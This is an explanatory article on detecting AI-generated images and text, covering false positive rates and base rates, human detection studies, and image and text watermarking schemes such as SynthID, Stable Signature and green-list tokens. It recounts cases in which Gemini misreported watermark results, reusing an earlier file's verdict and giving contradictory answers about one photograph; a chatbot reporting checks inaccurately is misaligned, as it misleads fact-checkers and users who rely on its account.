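# Detecting AI-generated images and harmful text from model outputs

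## What a detector decides and how its errors are counted

A detector of AI-generated or harmful content takes a finished image or passage of text and returns a number, called the score. It flags content that scores above a set threshold and passes the rest. Social media platforms, schools, newsrooms and the companies that run AI models use detectors for two jobs. Origin detection means deciding whether a model produced the content. Harm detection means deciding whether the content breaks a stated safety policy, whoever produced it. In both jobs the detector often has only the output to work with. A picture in a feed, for example, comes with no reliable record of the software, prompt or person behind it.

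### Origin and harm

Detecting AI origin and detecting harm are easy to confuse because the cases that make the news tend to be both AI-generated and harmful. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran disinformation tests on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. Only one company showed real safety improvements since the spring. A fake election picture is typically a deepfake, an image made or altered by AI that shows a person or event falsely, and it should trigger both an origin detector and a harm detector. Most content belongs in another cell of the table because it is not both AI-generated and harmful.

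| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a model | A generated watercolour of a lighthouse for a birthday card | A fake election image of the kind Ahmed and Doyle tested for |
| Made by a person | A holiday photograph | A death threat that someone typed by hand |

A perfect origin detector flags the top row and a perfect harm detector flags the right-hand column. Suppose a person types a threat and a language model produces the same threat, word for word. Both copies should get the same harm verdict but different origin verdicts. A program that reads only the text gives both copies the same score, so it must get one of the origins wrong. It can detect origin only from traces left in the text when it was produced.

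Deepfakes complicate the separation between origin and harm a little, because they do harm by being false, and a generated origin is evidence of falsity. But origin alone doesn't determine whether an image misleads. A genuine photograph of a riot misleads just as well if its caption gives the wrong year, and a generated picture of a candidate in an obviously impossible scene deceives nobody.

Origin and harm verdicts also differ in what makes them correct. An origin verdict is right or wrong as a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the fact. A harm verdict is right or wrong only relative to a written policy, so two companies with different policies can label the same passage differently without either making a mistake. Origin is not always clear-cut, mostly when people mix photographs with generated parts. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes a picture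 of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace on a golf course. Gemini, Google's chatbot, classed Grimace as an addition to a real photograph of the two men, but Google's own image tools had made the whole scene. If Gemini had been right, neither "generated" nor "genuine" would have described the picture well.

### How models make pictures and text

How a model works determines what a detector can find. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of these images and real photographs and scores how likely each one is to be real. Throughout training, the discriminator is adjusted to tell the two apart and the generator is adjusted to produce images that the discriminator scores as real, so the generator is in effect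 trained to evade a detector.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step, with the user's text prompt steering each step. Autoregressive image models represent an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. They predict each code from the ones before it, and a decoder then turns the sequence into pixels.

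Language models are autoregressive as well. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns every token *i* in its vocabulary a number *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is, with a low value concentrating the probability on the most likely tokens. Entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, measures in bits how widely the probability is spread at a given position. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability is on one token. If that token has 99% and one other token has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits. When entropy is low, the model has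 few likely tokens to choose from, which leaves little room for anything that would distinguish its text from a person's.

Many detectors work on an embedding of the image or text rather than directly on its pixels or letters. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers produced by a neural network, and inputs the network treats as similar get similar lists. A simpler program can then draw a boundary between the lists for generated items and those for genuine ones, or between the lists for harmful and harmless items. Which differences the embedding preserves depends on the network's training, and a detector cannot use a difference that is lost in the conversion.

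### What evidence an output can hold

A watermark is evidence placed on purpose, a hidden statistical signal that the producer puts in an output for a matching detector to find. Google opened a public checking site, SynthID.com, on 7 October 2026, where anyone can upload an image or video. Novak reports that it can detect only fakes made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A file that tests negative could therefore have come from a camera or from any other company's generator.

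Other evidence gets into the output by accident. Image generators that enlarge a coarse picture into a fine one can leave faint repeating patterns in the pixels. Language models tend to pick words they assign a high probability more consistently than human writers do. These traces are useful because detectors can look for them without the producer's cooperation, but nobody guarantees that they will be there, and they can change whenever a company changes its model.

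A detector can also use meaning, which is what the picture shows or the text says. A sixth finger, a shadow that falls the wrong way or a machine that could not function may reveal that an image was generated. Harm detection depends almost entirely on meaning, because a watermark carries no information about harm, whether the generated image shows a lighthouse or is an election fake.

### Counting right and wrong flags

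Errors are counted the same way whatever evidence a detector uses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target items, whether generated or harmful, that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine or harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates and never lowers either, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly.

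For example, a platform might receive 100,000 images, 2% of them AI-generated, and use a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The detector catches nine in ten of the generated images, but only 1,800 of its 6,700 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. A flagged image is therefore probably a genuine photograph. This happens even though the software is working properly, because genuine images outnumber generated ones by 49 to 1, and wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

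Bayes' rule gives the general relation, and it is simplest in odds:

odds that a flagged item is a target = (targets : non-targets) × (TPR / FPR)

Here the starting odds are 1 to 49, and a flag multiplies them by 90/5 = 18, which gives 18 to 49, or a precision of about 27%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while holding the TPR at 90% raises the multiplier to 900. Wrong flags then fall from 4,900 to 98, and precision rises to about 95%. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% at the original 5% FPR would raise precision only to 29%. When the target is rare, almost all the possible gain in precision comes from lowering the FPR.

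The same detector, with the same TPR of 90%, looks very different as the target becomes more or less common:

| Share of targets | Precision at FPR 5% | Precision at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 2% | 27% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |

The last row matters most for harm detection on services where nearly all the traffic is innocent. The first row describes the usual laboratory test, which has equal numbers of generated and genuine items. On that test set, the example detector has a precision of 95% and an accuracy of 92.5%. Both figures are correct for that set, but they do not transfer to a feed with a different mix. Accuracy is also misleading on the feed, where the detector scores 94.9% but a program that never flags anything would score 98%.

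Vanderbilt University made this kind of calculation when it switched off Turnitin's AI-text detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%. The university had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so even at that rate the detector might have wrongly flagged about 750. This estimate assumes that students wrote every paper themselves, but it would still be in the hundreds even if a good many papers were AI-generated.

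Research papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random target item scores higher than a random non-target item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The name stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic, which is the curve of TPR against FPR across all possible thresholds. Because the AUROC compares one target with one non-target at a time, it does not reflect how rare the targets are. It also weights all false positive rates equally, including the large part of the range that no platform would tolerate.

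Two invented detectors show how different detectors with the same AUROC can be. The first gives 90% of generated images a higher score than any genuine image, and scores the other 10% exactly as if they were genuine. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The second gives 5% of genuine images, say heavily retouched ones, a higher score than any generated image, and ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is also 0.95. On the 100,000 images, the first can catch 1,800 generated images without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. The second must wrongly flag 4,900 genuine images before it catches any generated ones. The TPR at a fixed low FPR is more useful for comparing them. At an FPR of 0.1%, for example, it is 90% for the first and zero for the second.

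Measuring a low false positive rate takes many genuine images. If a detector flags none of *n* genuine images, its true FPR may still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 500 images, that is an FPR of 0.6%, which on the platform above would mean a precision of 75%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine images with no false flags, and these have to resemble the images the detector will be used on.

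### How well people do

Human judgement is the natural baseline for detection, and it has worsened as generators have improved. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy, in an experiment where 165 users completed 233 sessions of 20 images each. The images came from a pool of 120 deliberately difficult ones, which combined real pictures from a public web collection with Midjourney counterparts. Users took 7.3 seconds per image on average and improved little with repeated attempts.

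How well people detect AI-generated images depends a good deal on which images they see. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz and found that 62% of the judgements were correct. Players did best on portraits and worst on landscapes.

A single percentage also doesn't show how often people mistake real photographs for generated ones. Someone who calls every picture fake correctly identifies all the generated ones. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* measured both sides in September 2025 by showing 301 US adults six real images and six from a recent Google model. They correctly identified 52% of the generated images and 49% of the real ones, which gives a TPR of 52% and an FPR of 51%. On the example platform, a flag from one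 of these respondents would raise the probability that an image is generated from 2% to about 2.04%.

Untrained people can do worse than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and picked the one that was "not real". The share of correct picks in such a task directly estimates a person's AUROC. Super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces, performed around chance, and ordinary participants fell below it. A score reliably below chance means that people perceive a difference but take the synthetic face for the real one. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports on 125 participants, 36 of them super-recognisers. The ordinary observers did only slightly better than chance but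 felt sure of their answers.

People often take an odd-looking face for the fake, although oddness is more typical of real faces. Dawel, George and colleagues at the Australian National University (ANU) built a method on the idea that training might correct this error, and published it as *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. They started from the idea that generated faces lie too close to the average. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a generator composes a new face partly from patterns common to all the faces in its training data, so the result tends to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than a real face, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People rate these six qualities quite reliably.

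The 45 participants first took a test. They then trained in six blocks of 96 tasks, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. In each task they saw a face, learned whether it was real or generated, and rated it on one of the broad qualities. Nobody told them whether a high rating suggested a real face or a generated one. They then took another test with faces that had not appeared in the training. In one version they had to find the single generated face among three. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, gives the average accuracy on this version as 40% before training and 80% after. Guessing would yield 33%, so the first figure is only slightly better than chance, and neither is directly comparable with the 54% from tests with two possible answers. Every participant improved. A control study in which people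 took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation, and a laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada obtained equally strong results with new participants. The training took less than an hour, according to UVic News' *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

Participants in the three-face task must choose exactly one face, so they cannot raise their score merely by becoming more suspicious, as has happened in other training studies. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* randomly divided 184 people into a trained and an untrained group. Training raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points, but the trained group caught more synthetic faces and misjudged more real ones, as any detector does when its threshold is lowered. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*,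 by contrast, 32 analysts improved by 9 points after half an hour's instruction, mainly because their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. Where generated images are rare, the analysts' kind of improvement is far more useful because it lowers the false positive rate.

The ANU result does not yet include a TPR and an FPR for faces that arrive one at a time, in a feed where most are real. It also rests on one generator, StyleGAN3, a GAN that specialises in faces. Dawel argues in ANU Reporter's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that lessons in spotting visible flaws have had limited success, partly because generators now make fewer of them. That may be slightly too harsh, because the super-recogniser experiments used such flaws, with feedback on each answer, and performance improved significantly. Averageness could well be the more durable clue, because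 it follows from how generators learn. But Dawel and colleagues say that the clues may shift with other models, and they have no evidence yet that retraining on new images would keep up.

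## Testing an image for a watermark

A watermark lets software establish an image's origin without judging how the picture looks. Averageness and other accidental clues may fade as generators improve, but producers control how strong their watermarks are. This method works only on images whose producer added a watermark.

A company can add a watermark to a finished image or build it into the generator. The choice determines who can use the method and how much work it takes to check an image.

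### Marking a finished image

SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023, uses two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished image and makes small changes to its pixels. A decoder takes any image and returns a score for the presence of the mark. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain, engineers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a training image. A program then alters the marked copy at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and does the same to an unmarked copy. The decoder scores both, and training adjusts the two networks so that the marked copy scores higher and the unmarked one lower. In symbols, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

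ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, τ the random alteration, ℓ the penalty for a wrong verdict and *d* the difference a viewer would perceive between the original and the marked copy. The main trade-off is in the choice of the limit ε, because a larger ε allows a mark that survives stronger alterations but is easier to see.

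After training, engineers set the threshold on the decoder's score to get the false positive rate they want. The encoder can also embed a message, called the payload, which might identify the company or model that produced the image. SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, fits a 136-bit payload into a 512 by 512 pixel image. The decoder scores whether a watermark is present separately from reading the payload, so it can still detect the watermark in a degraded image whose payload is unreadable.

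Google chose this design mainly because it runs many generators and keeps replacing them. One encoder can mark the output of all of them, whereas marks tied to each generator would require more and more detectors. Google also expects to check images orders of magnitude more often than it marks them, so a fast decoder is valuable. The encoder slightly alters each image it marks and adds a little processing time. Nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly, and the system can leave them unmarked.

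Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday alteration, each at its most severe setting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of the marked images. The next best method, Meta's WAM, detected 83.37%. When several alterations were combined, SynthID-O detected 98.06% and WAM detected 55.96%. These are Google's results for its own product, and they cover ordinary editing rather than deliberate removal, which is harder to withstand.

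### Marking through the generator

Many diffusion models generate a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate network turns into pixels. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) put the watermark in that network. They first trained an encoder and a message reader together, much as Google does, and discarded the encoder. They then adjusted the pixel-producing network until the reader found the same 48-bit message in all the network's images, with a penalty that kept the images close to those of the original network. This adjustment took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor.

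Stable Signature suits a company that gives its model away because the watermark comes from the network's weights. The open-source release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, added its watermark in a separate step, which users could switch off by disabling one line of code. Stable Signature has no such step, although an attacker can still try to remove the watermark by training the network further.

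Other methods put the mark in the random noise from which diffusion starts. Tree-Ring takes the Fourier transform of this noise, which describes it as a sum of waves, and writes a pattern of concentric rings into the result. It then converts the result back into noise, and the model generates an image from it as usual. To check an image, a program runs the diffusion process in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then compares the Fourier transform of that estimate with the rings.

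Gaussian Shading also uses the starting noise but leaves its overall distribution unchanged. The program copies a message many times and encrypts the copies so that their bits look random. Each encrypted bit determines whether a noise value comes from the positive or the negative half of the bell curve. Because zeros and ones are equally common, the values together still follow the full curve. The detector reverses the diffusion, recovers the bits from the signs and takes a majority vote among the copies of each message bit. If the owner reuses the same key and message, every image starts from the same pattern of signs, which can make the generator's output less varied.

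Pseudorandom codes avoid this repetition by drawing a fresh pattern of signs for every image. No efficient program can distinguish these patterns from coin flips without the secret key. A detector that has the key can recognise a pattern even if the reversal recovers many of the signs incorrectly.

| Method | Where the mark enters | What the generator's owner must do | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
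| SynthID | Finished pixels | Pass each image through the encoder | The trained decoder |
| Stable Signature | Network that produces the pixels | Retrain that network for each message | The trained reader and the message |
| Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, pseudorandom codes | Starting noise | Choose the noise with a secret pattern or key | The pattern or key, and a diffusion model to run in reverse |

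Running a diffusion model in reverse takes many passes through a large network. This is tolerable for one disputed photograph, but a platform would need a lot of computing power to do it for billions of uploads.

### Counting matching bits

When the watermark is a fixed message, testing for it means counting matching bits. In Stable Signature, the watermark reader extracts 48 bits from an image, and a program flags the image if enough of them match the owner's message.

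An unmarked photograph also produces 48 bits, because the reader always returns something. If those bits behave like fair coin flips, about 24 of them will match by luck. There are 2⁴⁸ possible readings, about 281 trillion, and 87.8 million of them match the message in at least 41 places. Therefore

P(at least 41 matches) = Σᵢ₌₄₁⁴⁸ C(48, *i*) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 in 10 million. Here C(48, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits match. Lowering the threshold to 40 would raise the probability to 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR below one in a million. It also lets the detector recognise a marked image in which editing has spoiled up to seven bits.

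A company that gives each customer a different message has to compare every image with all the messages, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match. For 1,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues raised the threshold to 44.

At a far stricter FPR of one in a billion, the test still caught 99% of unaltered generated images. It caught 84% after a crop that kept only a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. Detection also depends on which part of the picture the crop keeps, since the watermark reader could recover nothing from a patch of blue sky. The detection rates were measured, but the one-in-a-billion FPR was calculated from the coin-flip formula.

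That formula assumes that an unmarked image yields random, independent bits, which neural networks don't naturally produce. In the first version of the reader, one bit was 1 on about 95% of unmarked images. The researchers then added a correction to remove average biases and correlations between bits. Afterwards, the most biased bit still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.52 in a simulation with true coin flips.

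Small departures from the assumption can have large effects. If the reader's biases favour the owner's message, so that each bit of an unmarked photograph matches with probability 60% instead of 50%, the probability of at least 41 matches rises to about 1.3 in 10,000, some 400 times the stated rate. A billion genuine photographs would then produce 127,000 false flags instead of about 310. Correlation between bits has a similar effect. If bits matched or failed only in pairs, the 48 bits would amount to 24 coin flips, and the probability would be 1.4 in 10,000.

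Fernandez and colleagues checked their corrected reader on 1.4 million real photographs, using ten random messages. The average false positive rate followed the formula closely and was slightly lower than predicted at the lowest rates. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The average over all possible messages always agrees with the formula, however biased the reader is, because a randomly chosen message matches any fixed set of bits only by chance. A particular message could still match the reader's biases and produce more false positives than the formula predicts, so a company should test the message it intends to use.

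Gowal and colleagues avoid the coin-flip assumption by comparing each image's score with the scores of *n* images known to be unmarked:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 9 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the one under test, *p* is 0.1%. Flagging only images with a *p* of 0.1% or less holds the FPR to 0.1%. Comparing the score with those of images known to be marked also lets the system decline to answer when the score would be plausible for either group. The method relies on comparison images that resemble those people will submit, and it needs about a million of them to support an FPR of one in a million.

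### SynthID in public use

Google had marked more than 10 billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark by October 2025. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* put the total at over 100 billion images and videos in May 2026 and announced that OpenAI, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were adopting the watermark. Nvidia was already a partner for AI-generated video. By 7 October, the count had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These counts show the scale of the system but not what share of all generated images carries the mark.

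*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google had limited the detector to selected testers for more than a year before opening it to the public that day. The detector also accepts audio and covers four companies, with Apple's tools due to be added. Google bars bulk queries, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), so the site can check individual files but can't screen a platform's uploads.

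Fact-checkers had already been using SynthID, Google's watermark, for some time. In the summer of 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, connected to tubes. It was plausible because McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark on 8 July and identified the image as AI-generated. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* credits the detection to the watermark's ability to survive screenshots. In September a SynthID watermark also showed that a supposed photograph of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh came from OpenAI's tools, according to *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating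 online* (2026) by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact.

Watermarks don't always survive, though. In a small test by eWeek, OpenAI's checking site recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. At the time, Google's and OpenAI's checkers also failed to recognise each other's images, so a user could get opposite answers about the same file from the two.

### Decoder errors and chatbot errors

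Before October, most people could check for Google's watermark only by asking Gemini, which put a language model between them and the decoder. According to Google's instructions, quoted by the technology news site Mind Matters, Gemini checks for the watermark and will "use its own reasoning" in its reply. A wrong answer can therefore come from a wrong score, or from a chatbot that misreports the score or never obtains one.

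In July 2026, Lead Stories, an American fact-checking organisation, found that Gemini could give wrong watermark verdicts when two files were uploaded to the same chat. Schenk's *Warning* describes testing a Gemini-made picture of a robot and a real photograph of a man, then videos, and reversing the order. Gemini always gave the second file the first file's verdict. If the real photograph came first, Gemini reported no watermark in the generated picture, and if the generated picture came first, it reported a watermark in the real photograph. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Starting a new chat for each file avoided it, and on 16 July Google reported that it had fixed the problem. The pattern is consistent with the chatbot reusing an old result and gives no reason to doubt the watermark decoder.

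In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the crying version through Gemini. The first answer was that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. The second didn't mention SynthID, called the picture an authentic photograph, and described the crying woman as stoic. The third was that SynthID had found that the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first result and did not explain why the answers differed.

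The second answer was evidently the chatbot's mistake, since it described a different expression from the one in the picture. The conflict between the first and third answers is harder to explain. A decoder normally gives identical files the same score, so the surrounding software is the more likely cause, but Google could also have changed the decoder or its threshold between the two tests. The Intercept had no other way to check for the watermark, so it could not tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative.

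A standalone detector doesn't rely on a chatbot, but it can still make mistakes. Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to correct, but the evidence that the images were genuine came from people with an interest in saying so.

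Some wrong flags are to be expected. People had used Gemini's watermark check 50 million times by May 2026. If half of those checks were on unmarked files, a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 25,000 wrong flags. Google may well use a stricter threshold.

### Edited images and signed records

The phrase "made or edited" covers two very different situations. In the McConnell picture, AI invented the scene. In the Levy Armstrong picture, someone altered a photograph of a real arrest. Someone might also use an AI tool to remove a litter bin from the background of a family photograph. If the tool's maker marks edited images, all three pictures can carry the same watermark, and the detector's result will be correct each time, but it won't show how much of the picture AI changed or whether the change matters. People can also share an edited picture without knowing that AI was involved,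 for example when a colleague has retouched it, so they may sincerely deny that AI was used even when the detector is right.

Signed metadata can provide an image's missing history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for records called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches to the file a record of how the image was captured, which tools changed it and whether they used AI, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the image data, and any later change to the image gives a different hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

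A signed Content Credentials record can support the claim that a photograph is genuine, which a watermark for AI images cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach Content Credentials in its built-in camera app, and Gemini began checking them in May 2026. The signature confirms who issued the record and that the file still matches it. It doesn't guarantee that the scene was real, because a camera will also produce a valid record for a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

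Metadata is easily lost because it is stored alongside an image's pixels rather than in them. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard it when users upload an image. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the pixels, but it can hold little data. The 136 bits in SynthID-O amount to 17 bytes, enough for an identification number but far too few for an editing history. Companies therefore use both methods, so that the watermark can still show that an AI tool was involved if the more detailed metadata is lost. A watermark can also hold a number that software uses to look up a stored copy of the lost metadata.

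### When the detector finds no mark

An image may test negative because it came from a camera or from a generator that the detector doesn't cover. An image from a covered generator can also test negative if the encoder skipped it for being too uniform, if editing damaged the watermark, or if someone removed the watermark on purpose.

A negative result is only weak evidence that an image is genuine, as the example platform from the previous section shows. The platform received 100,000 images, of which 2,000 were AI-generated. Suppose that half of these came from companies that use the watermark, and that the detector achieves the rates Google measured, a TPR of 99.72% on marked images and an FPR of 0.1%. It would flag about 1,000 generated images and 98 genuine ones, so 91% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss about 1,000 generated images. A negative result would therefore lower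 the probability that an image is generated only from 2% to 1%.

Fact-checkers usually start with a picture that already looks suspicious. If they think there is a 50% chance that it is AI-generated, a positive result from the same detector raises that probability to 99.8%, while a negative result lowers it only to 33%. If just a tenth of comparable fakes carry a readable watermark, a negative result lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%.

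## Testing text for a watermark

Text watermarks are added while the model is writing, because readers see every word and would notic​e the kind of widespread changes that an encoder can hide in an image's pixels. The watermark makes the random draw of each token depend on a secret key, so that someone with the key can later check whether a passage fits it. The main methods date from 2022 to 2024, but most large AI companies adopted them only in 2026, when the European Union began to require marks in AI-generated text.

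### Counting green tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known early scheme in 2023. Before each token, a program computes a hash of the secret key and the previous token. The hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, and it determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for each green token, and the usual formula turns all the scores into probabilities. A δ of 2 raises a combined green probability of 50% to 88%. The split changes from position to position, so the scheme doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

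The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key picks green tokens about half the time. For a passage of *T* tokens with *G* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above half. With 130 green tokens out of 200, *z* = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. On the usual bell-curve approximation, unmarked text scores this high by luck about once in 100,000 passages. A shorter passage with the same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence. With 39 green tokens out of 60, *z* is only 2.32, which luck produces about once in 100 passages.

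As with the bits of an image watermark, this calculation assumes that the counts are independent. A contract that repeats "the Supplier shall" forty times breaks the assumption, because a token always has the same colour when it follows the same token. Detectors therefore count each pair of tokens only once.

The drawback of green lists is that they change what the model writes. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", one token had a probability of 99% and another had 1%. Averaged over all possible splits, a δ of 2 raises the probability of the unlikely token to 2.3%, which more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. A smaller δ does less damage but produces fewer extra green tokens to count.

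### Replacing the random numbers

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then at OpenAI, proposed a scheme in 2022 that leaves the model's probabilities alone. The key replaces only the random numbers that the program uses to draw from them. A pseudorandom function takes the key, the last few tokens (the window) and a candidate token *v*, and returns a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look like ordinary random ones. The program then writes the token with the largest value of

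*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

where *p*ᵥ is the token's probability. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the function returns 0.5 for "grey" and 0.8 for "overcast". The two values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so the program writes "overcast". With another window the numbers would differ, and "grey" would win 60% of the time.

This is Gumbel-max sampling. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a race to explain why it preserves the probabilities. Each token runs a random distance, −ln *R*ᵥ, at speed *p*ᵥ, and the first to finish becomes the next token. The distances follow an exponential distribution, so each token's chance of winning is proportional to its speed.

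For each token in a passage, the detector recomputes *R* and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *R*). These scores average 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because a watermarked generator tends to choose tokens with a large *R*. Without a watermark, the total score over *n* different positions follows a known distribution, so the detector can calculate how often unmarked text would score at least as high.

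The average score rises more when the model had more choice. When *N* tokens are equally likely, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The last column below shows how many standard deviations a typical marked passage of 200 tokens would score above the average for unmarked text.

| Choice at each position | Entropy | Average score | Standard deviations above unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0 |
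| Two tokens, at 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1 bit | 1.50 | 7.1 |
| Eight equally likely tokens | 3 bits | 2.72 | 24.3 |

A threshold with a 1% false positive rate lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. At one bit per token, the watermark is easy to find in 200 tokens, but in the second row the test almost always misses it, even though the scheme and key are the same.

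### SynthID's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and runs in Gemini, chooses the next token in a knockout tournament. The program draws some candidates, say eight, from the model's probabilities, and the same token can be drawn several times. For each round, it uses the key and the window to assign every token a 0 or a 1. The candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. After three rounds one candidate is left, and the program writes it.

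Likely tokens win more often because they enter the tournament more often. The key is equally likely to favour either of two opponents, so on average the tournament doesn't change the probabilities. But it does leave a trace, because when two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. When both opponents are the same token, the winner has a 1 only half the time, so a tournament in which all eight candidates are "Paris" leaves no trace. The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for each token in a passage and checks whether their average is above one half.

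Anthropic chose a version of this method for Claude, as it explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company is marking text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to restrict the watermark to the EU. The mark doesn't identify the user, and Anthropic's key can't show whether another company's model wrote a passage.

### What "distortion-free" means

Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text are both distortion-free, a term that sounds broader than it is. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TTMARK*, give the standard definition. A watermark is distortion-free if, for every token *x* and every preceding text,

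average over keys *k* of *P*_w(*x* | *k*) = *P*_M(*x*)

Here *P*_M is the model's own probability for the token, and *P*_w is the token's probability when the watermark uses the key *k*. Green lists fail this condition, as the example of the wrong capital shows.

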